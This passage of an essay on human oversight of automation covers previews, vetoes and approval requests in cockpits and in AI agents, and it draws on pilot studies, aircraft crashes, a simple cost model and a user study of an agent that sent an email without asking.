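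It may help if the agent does more of the adapting. A program that can predict the player's next step could fetch the plate she is about to need, without her having to read anything. In the handover experiment, though, it was reasonable for the person to adapt, because the robot's top speed was 0.35 metres a second and most people walk about three times as fast, so a detour takes them less time. The trials still took longer, perhaps because people had set off in one direction before they noticed the hint.

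Reading and writing messages also take time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 68 people make burgers in a similar kitchen with a language-model agent. Depending on the group, both the person and the agent, only one of them, or neither could send messages. Teams performed worst when both could. Most participants found messages a burden, and many overlooked them while they were busy. They learned what the agent was doing mostly by watching it.

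One-way messages did not lower performance in the same way, which suggests that much of the drop came from having to write as well as read. A preview asks for no reply, so it should interfere with work less than a conversation does. It still takes time, though, and *Timing the Message* (2025) points out that robot planners usually treat communication as instantaneous or as taking a single time step. A robot that plans on this assumption will tend to announce too much, because it underestimates the time each message takes.

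Information can also fail to help even when it is easy to read. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, analysed data from 279 people who played a game in which they walked to a workstation while an agent inferred which one they were heading for and brought the right tool. Some players could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, some could press a button to see them, and the rest could not see them. The display showed the agent's belief about the player's destination, not the agent's next move, although players could infer much about the move from it.

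The three groups needed almost the same number of steps (p = 0.97) and amount of time (p = 0.93), and they reported similar workloads. The study had enough players to detect a large benefit. Of the players who could always see the display, 49 percent described deliberately trying to influence the agent, for instance by steering it towards the right toolbox. This did not get them the tool any sooner, perhaps because players without the display already walked in ways that made their destination obvious.

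Amitai and colleagues conclude that the display still improved how people saw the collaboration, but their evidence is limited. Satisfaction scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.11), so the conclusion rests on players' written comments, which were sorted into themes with ChatGPT and then checked by the researchers. The researchers also cite an experiment by Pérez-D'Arpino and others with expert operators of a remote robot, in which sharing intentions raised trust and the perceived quality of the collaboration without significantly improving performance.

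A pleasant partner has some value even if it doesn't raise the score, since people may keep using a robot they like while its makers improve it. But people may rate their teamwork as fluent even when they would do better without the preview, or even alone. None of the Overcooked studies described here reports how many soups participants could deliver with the agent switched off. That figure would show whether players who trust the agent enough to hand it their onions are right to do so.

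## Announcing, allowing a veto or asking for approval

Suppose the pilot's display shows "turning left 20°" while the other aircraft is on the left. Whether the preview helps her depends on how she can stop the turn, and on what the autopilot does if she never reads the message. The same preview can come with three arrangements of authority:

| Arrangement | What the display shows | If she does nothing | If she objects |
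|---|---|---|---|
| Announce and act | "Turning left 20°" | The aircraft turns | She has to disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand |
| Act unless stopped | "Turning left 20° in 10 seconds", with a cancel button | The aircraft turns | She presses the button and the aircraft flies straight on |
| Wait for approval | "Turn left 20°?", with an approve button | The aircraft flies straight on | She refuses and the aircraft flies straight on |

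Aviation researchers call the veto arrangement management by exception and the approval arrangement management by consent.

The aircraft flies straight on if the pilot ignores either a recommendation or a request for approval. But a pilot who follows a recommendation has to set the heading herself, and might notice while turning the dial that the number is odd. She can approve a turn just by pressing a button, without thinking about where the turn leads.

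With a veto, the pilot can cancel the turn only during the lead time. Early in the ten seconds, she may have little evidence that the turn is wrong, and by the time the evidence is clear, she may have no time left to cancel. Cancelling also doesn't remove the traffic, so if she stops the turn in the last second, she still has to find another way out of the conflict.

The autopilot can't detect the reason for the pilot's silence either. She may agree with the turn, or she may be talking to air traffic control or unconscious. When approval is required, a button press at least shows that someone was present and conscious.

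### What pilots prefer

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots by Olson and Sarter, asked about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical.

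These exceptions make sense. If a turn can wait a minute, asking about it does little harm, but a pilot busy with an engine fault may not want to be asked about a small change of speed. Time pressure is harder to deal with because it leaves the pilot little time to check the action and makes a delay more dangerous. Pilots who would hand over authority when time is short accept that nobody may check the action.

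Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2 percent said that automation had surprised them at some point. That may be why they want it to ask for their approval, but the survey doesn't show that asking would prevent surprises. It would do so only if pilots could recognise a bad proposal.

### What pilots approve by mistake

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Every descent contained a different conflict, which the pilot could prevent by refusing the automation's proposal or by intervening.

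In some conflicts, the instruction itself contained goals that the aircraft could not meet together. In others, the instruction was sound but the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposed actions go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting the second kind, and they were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

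Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. A preview should help with the second problem, but only if it includes the part of the action the pilot doesn't expect.

Olson (2001) gives an example of how this can happen in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. When a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude limits programmed for the descent, because the limits may no longer apply. Pilots often don't notice. Olson explains that pilots of highly automated aircraft have moved from scanning all their instruments to checking particular indications that the system is doing what they expect. This helps them catch an expected change that fails to happen, but they can easily miss an extra change that nobody asked for.

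Suppose the flight computer asks "Change runway to 27?" The pilot reads the request and approves it because she wants runway 27. The request is accurate, but it omits that the change also deletes her altitude limits. If it were "Change runway to 27 and delete 4 altitude limits?", she would know what she was approving. The case for adding these words is stronger than the case for adding a reason or a confidence figure, because they describe part of the action.

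In one simulator study that Olson reviews, nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it. The page was full of similar-looking numbers. A designer therefore can't assume that an operator who clicks "approve" has checked everything above the button.

The experiment shows that an operator with the right to refuse an action may still be unable to see why she should. It does not show that consent works worse than a veto, because all of its pilots worked under management by consent, and pilots with a cancel button would have had to spot the same conflicts.

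### Commands that mean something else, and vetoes that don't work

Two crashes that Olson describes show other ways formal authority can fail. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to program a descent at an angle of 3.0 degrees. Because of the active autopilot mode, the computer treated their entry as a command to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway.

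The crew had authorised the descent in the sense that they entered the number. A preview of the result, such as "descending at 3,300 feet per minute", would have made the misunderstanding visible before the aircraft acted on it. They might still have missed it, but an approval request that only repeated their entry would not have revealed it.

At Nagoya in April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot adjusted the aircraft's trim to climb while the pilots tried to continue down to the runway. Pushing against the controls did not override the autopilot, and the pilots did not realize that it was causing their difficulty. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

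The pilots at Nagoya could in principle have disengaged the autopilot, but they had to know that it was the problem, and the action that comes naturally to a pilot did not stop it. A designer who offers a veto should therefore check that it works through the control an alarmed operator will reach for. Otherwise the operator may feel in control when they are not, which also matters for judging acceptance.

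### Better routine work, worse recovery

Asking for approval slows the system down, so designers want to know what they gain by keeping a person involved. The usual answer comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation.

They counted the degree of automation as higher if the automation did more within a stage of the work or took over a later stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently a measure rose or fell as the degree of automation increased. It ranges from −1, if the measure always fell, to +1, if it always rose.

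With more automation, people and machines together did better at routine work (+0.51 on average). When the automation broke down and people had to resume the task by hand, those who had worked with more automation did worse (−0.34 on average). Situation awareness also fell as automation increased (−0.29). The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall farther.

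The losses seemed most likely when the automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. Whether the autopilot announces a turn, allows a veto or asks for approval, it has already chosen the turn by the time the preview appears, so even asking for approval may not keep the pilot in the loop. To help only with analysis, where the losses seemed less likely, the autopilot would have to show the pilot the converging courses and let her choose a heading.

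The figures show a tendency across small experiments, only some of which measured recovery. None of the averages isolates the effect of adding a veto or an approval button to an otherwise identical system. Jamieson and Skraaning call the selection of the 18 studies reasonable, but they think simple and complex systems differ in kind and doubt that such data can predict performance in complex ones. The trade-off is a good reason to test how operators recover, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much worse a particular crew will do.

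### Twenty-four Army aviators

The most direct recent test of who should decide comes from a US Army laboratory. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 qualified Army aviators do four tasks at once on a computer: put out warning lights, follow radio instructions addressed to them, keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and manage fuel tanks.

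A program estimated each pilot's workload from the tasks under way. When the estimate rose above a threshold, the program started a handover of a task to automation, and when the estimate fell below a lower threshold, it started a handover back to the pilot. The automation aimed to score 80 percent on three of the tasks and 85 percent on the circle, which is about as good as a novice or slightly better.

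Each pilot worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions, which combined two ways of handing over a task with two displays. In voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff and the pilot decided whether to make it, much as under the approval arrangement. In forced handoffs, the program moved the task by itself, and the pilot could not refuse or reverse it.

The opaque display showed only the switches. The transparent display added a panel with the estimated workload, the thresholds, and some control over how the program made its decisions. This gave pilots a partial preview, since they could foresee a handoff when the estimate climbed towards the threshold, but not necessarily which task would move.

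The average scores below come from the report. The first four measures are better when higher.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio task (out of 100) | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
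| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Who decided on the handoff mattered most for the radio task and for understanding the situation, and pilots did better on both when the handoff was voluntary. Averaged over the two displays, they scored 69 on the radio task when they decided and 44 when the program did. Their scores for understanding the situation were 0.84 and 0.64. The researchers measured understanding by freezing the task and asking questions, which is more reliable than asking pilots afterwards how aware they had felt.

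One of the example questions was which tasks had been automated during the previous round. A pilot who switched the tasks over herself can answer this more easily, so the gain partly reflects memory of her own decisions. That memory has some value, because a pilot who doesn't know she is doing a task by hand will neglect it, but it is a narrower benefit than a better understanding of the whole situation.

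Pilots also spent about 13 percent of their viewing time on the automated fuel task after voluntary handoffs, compared with 26 percent after forced ones. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, and believe that forced handoffs eroded it. However, the automation made many mistakes, so less watching could equally be complacency. The pilots' own trust ratings did not differ significantly.

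The results for the displays are harder to use because the average scores contradict most of Vogl and colleagues' conclusions. They conclude that the transparent display raised workload, worsened multitasking and monitoring, and left pilots less able to anticipate events. But on average, multitasking efficiency and anticipation were higher with the transparent display, monitoring of the warning lights was slightly better, and pilots rated the workload as almost the same.

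The tests behind the conclusion combine many measures into one comparison, so they can show that results with the two displays differed, but not which display was better. Assuming that the table's display labels were swapped would not make the report consistent either, because understanding was lower with the panel, as the conclusion claims, and switching the labels would reverse that result.

This matters because the report recommends opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default for Army aircraft, with transparency only in training or on demand. But *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier literature review from the same laboratory, recommended that displays keep pilots informed of the system's decisions as it makes them and of what it will do in the near future. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, the new study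 is weak grounds for abandoning that advice.

The advice on handoffs is sounder because the averages support it. But Vogl and colleagues did not test a veto, and their forced handoffs gave pilots no way to change the allocation of tasks. Pilots who can cancel a handoff within ten seconds might do nearly as well as pilots who have to approve it, with fewer interruptions. The researchers would reserve forced handoffs for emergencies such as avoiding a collision.

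### What a check is worth

Whether asking for approval is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong, how many of its mistakes the operator catches, and how much of her attention it takes. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off.

Let p be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, and H the harm if a wrong action goes ahead. Without approval, the expected harm per action is p × H. If the operator catches a share c of the wrong actions, approval prevents p × c × H of that harm.

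Each check costs k in time and attention. The operator will also refuse some sound actions by mistake. If she refuses a share f of them, and each refusal costs B in delay or lost benefit, the expected cost is (1 − p) × f × B. Approval pays when

p·c·H > k + (1 − p)·f·B

Suppose that one action in a hundred is wrong (p = 0.01) and a mistake does 1,000 units of harm (H = 1,000). The operator catches 60 percent of the wrong actions (c = 0.6) and refuses 5 percent of the sound ones (f = 0.05). Each refusal of a sound action does 10 units of harm (B = 10), and each check counts as 1 unit of harm (k = 1).

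- Harm prevented: 0.01 × 0.6 × 1000 = 6 units per action.
- Cost: 1 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.495 units per action.

Approval has a net benefit of about 4.5 units per action. If the operator stops reading carefully and catches only 10 percent of the wrong actions (c = 0.1), while everything else stays the same, approval prevents 0.01 × 0.1 × 1000 = 1 unit of harm. Its drawbacks still total 1.495 units, so the result is a net loss of about half a unit per action.

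With these numbers, approval breaks even when the operator catches about 15 percent of the errors (1.495 ÷ 10), or at 60 percent detection if a mistake does about 250 units of harm instead of 1,000. Approval is therefore easy to justify when a mistake would do serious harm and the operator is attentive, but it can easily be wasted on minor actions.

Collision avoidance differs from most other work in the model because a wrong refusal could do as much harm as a wrong turn. If the pilot refuses a sound turn or doesn't answer in time, the aircraft stays on its converging course. With B = 1000, requiring approval leads to a loss of 1 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 1000 = 50.5 units and prevents 6 units of harm. An approval step that blocks the action until someone answers is therefore a bad choice when a missing answer is dangerous.

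The same quantities apply to a veto, but their values change. If the pilot doesn't respond, sound turns still happen, so f is lower. But wrong turns also happen whenever she isn't looking, so c is lower too. If she looks at only half of the previews and catches 60 percent of the errors in them, she catches 30 percent overall. With f and k unchanged, that would prevent 3 units of harm, still twice the loss.

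The model makes three questionable simplifications. It treats all mistakes as equally harmful and equally easy to spot, but the pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment were worst at spotting the ones they didn't expect. It assumes that refusing a wrong action removes all the harm. It also counts only actions that the system proposes, so it ignores silent failures, when an operator who is used to being asked may take the lack of a request as a sign that nothing is wrong.

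### When approval becomes a habit

The arrangement itself could cause the drop from 60 percent to 10 percent. At an error rate of 1 percent, the operator sees an average of 99 sound requests for each wrong one, and she can learn to stop reading them, just as she can after a long run of correct previews.

A careless click takes less effort than a careful check. Suppose it takes only 0.2 units of effort, and that an inattentive operator approves almost everything and so never refuses a sound action. If she catches 10 percent of errors, asking for approval prevents 1 unit of harm for 0.2 units of effort and is still slightly worthwhile. If she catches only 1 percent, it prevents 0.1 units of harm and is a net loss again.

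Even when approval is slightly worthwhile, an organisation that believes a person checks every action may leave out other protection, such as a limit on what the system can do or a way to undo its actions. The right comparison is then between a careless approver and the protection she replaced. The inequality doesn't include this loss of protection.

Designers can't easily tell from approval rates whether people are approving out of habit. With the model's first set of numbers, the attentive operator correctly refuses 0.6 percent of all requests and mistakenly refuses 4.95 percent, so she approves about 94.4 percent. The inattentive operator with the same rate of mistaken refusals approves about 94.9 percent. The attentive operator prevents six times as much harm, but their approval rates differ by half a percentage point.

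A high approval rate can also mean that the system is good. An operator who never made a mistake would approve 99 percent of these requests. To measure c, an experimenter has to know which requests were wrong, for instance by planting a few harmless errors and counting how many the operator refuses. Planted errors would also keep the sequence of requests from being perfectly predictable, although an operator who knows about them may start looking for planted errors instead of real ones.

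Asking less often is another remedy, since each request uses some of a person's limited attention. Suppose a system takes 100 actions, of which 95 are easy to undo and would do 20 units of harm if wrong, while 5 can't be undone and would do 1,000. Each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the burden of checking is the same as before.

| What the operator approves | Errors caught | Harm prevented | Cost |
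|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 actions, attentively | 60% | 41.4 | 149.5 |
| All 100 actions, by habit | 10% | 6.9 | 149.5 |
| Only the 5 irreversible actions, attentively | 60% | 30.0 | 7.5 |

Asking only about the irreversible actions preserves most of the benefit with a twentieth of the requests. In the example, an operator asked five times is assumed to stay more attentive than one asked a hundred times. But even if both were equally attentive, the burden of checking the reversible actions would far outweigh the harm it prevented.

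### Software agents that act on a user's behalf

An AI agent that uses a computer can read files, browse the web, run commands and send messages after a short instruction. Its user is in the same position as the pilot, with two differences. Most office tasks can wait, so a request for approval rarely puts anyone in danger. The agent might also do a much wider range of things than an autopilot, which makes it harder for the user to form the expectations that pilots rely on.

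Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied how people react when such an agent acts without asking. Twenty computer science undergraduates did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. All of them had used chatbots, but none had used an agent of this breadth. After each task, they rated it on several scales from 1 to 5:

| Task | How well the agent did | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
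|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted the agent to ask first far more for the email than for any other task, and all 20 mentioned that it had sent the message without asking. Eighteen said they wanted a preview. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should review the message before it went out.

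Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for this reaction, in which a person accepts that the agent did a competent job but regrets that it acted without permission. They suggest that people care less about the stakes than about whether an action is irreversible and visible to others. Few students wanted the agent to ask before the assignment check, although the researchers had classed it as the task with the highest stakes. The agent only identified a file, which the student could inspect before doing anything with it.

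The explanation is plausible, but the study can't isolate it. The students also thought the agent did worst on the email, which may have lowered their trust. A mistake in an email to a professor is also more socially awkward than picking the wrong file. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several respects, and propose varying reversibility and visibility separately.

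The schedule task produced a smaller version of the same reaction. Eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder as well as answering in the chat. This resembles the conflicts that Olson and Sarter's pilots missed most often, in which the automation did more than they expected. A preview that shows only "creating your schedule" would leave out the saved file.

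After the session, 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews before actions and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. They rated their preference for approving important actions at 4.60 out of 5. The students wanted approval, but the study didn't test its effects. No version of the agent paused to ask, so nobody could catch an error at a prompt or get bored with the prompts. The students had also seen only one alarming email in 45 minutes, and they would probably answer differently after a month of confirming routine ones.

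Other research that Pochampally and colleagues cite suggests that people may not be good at finding the errors. A study by He and others found that people using language-model agents for everyday tasks easily misjudged how far to trust an agent whose plan looked plausible but contained subtle errors. Virk and Liu found that people who didn't program often overlooked critical flaws in an AI's analyses, even after an explicit warning that it makes mistakes. Pochampally and colleagues therefore recommend asking for confirmation before an irreversible step. But these findings also give reason to doubt that people will catch many errors when asked to confirm, unless the prompt makes the errors easy to see.

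### Previewing the plan or the last step

An agent can preview its whole plan at the start or stop just before a particular step. For the email task, the plan might be "read the meeting notes, write to the professor, send". The student can then object to the email altogether, but she can't catch a misspelling of the professor's name or a quote from the wrong meeting, because the agent hasn't written anything yet. If the agent stops just before sending, she can see the recipient and the text.

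Approving the plan takes one check instead of several, and happens before the agent has wasted any work. But the agent may find something in the notes that changes what it should do next, as the cooking agent did when it kept switching tasks. The user's approval of the original plan may not cover the revised one. Pochampally and colleagues point out that previewing every step may be impossible when later steps depend on earlier results.

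They propose combining several controls. The agent would show a draft of an outgoing message or a comparison of the old and new versions of a file, and ask for confirmation before an action that is irreversible or visible to others. Users would set permissions by type of action, so that the agent always asks before sending an email, for example, but never before searching a folder. A running log would show which files the agent had touched. They also warn that too many settings may lead people to allow or forbid everything.

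In the cost model, this uses the user's attention where H is large. Software can often reduce H itself, an option a cockpit lacks. If the agent saves the old version of every file it changes, a wrong edit takes a minute to undo, and the log may be enough. An email program can hold a message for 30 seconds and show a cancel button, which gives the user a veto over an otherwise irreversible action. The delay only helps a user who is watching, though, and people may delegate a task so that they can do something else.

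Designers can also reduce the effort each check takes. *Preview, Accept or Discard?* (Berengueres, 2025) describes an interface that predicts which button a person wants to click next. When the person holds down two keys, a curved line connects the cursor to the predicted button. Releasing the keys together accepts the click, and releasing them one after the other discards it. The default cutoff between the two is 170 milliseconds. Tapping the spacebar shows the next most likely button.

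The aim was to reduce hand movement rather than to catch errors, and people moved their hands much less than with a trackpad. They took about as long as with a trackpad only when the predictions were as accurate as those of the best spell-checkers. The email test used predictions that were always right, so it can't show how many wrong clicks people would have stopped.

If the model's penalty for a check is 0.1 units instead of 1, the break-even point falls from 15 percent of errors caught to about 6 percent. But a gesture that takes a fraction of a second is easy to make without looking. That hardly matters for a click on "reply", but before a click on "send to all", the few seconds that a slower prompt takes may be the only time the user spends reading the list of recipients.

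Companies that run these agents record what users approve and refuse, so they are well placed to measure this. Approval rates alone won't settle it, for the reason given in the model. Companies would learn more from how often users refuse an action that later proves wrong, how often they undo one they approved, and whether both rates fall as users see more prompts. They could also test a new prompt on sandboxed tasks with known errors, such as an email addressed to the wrong professor, before relying on users to notice real errors.
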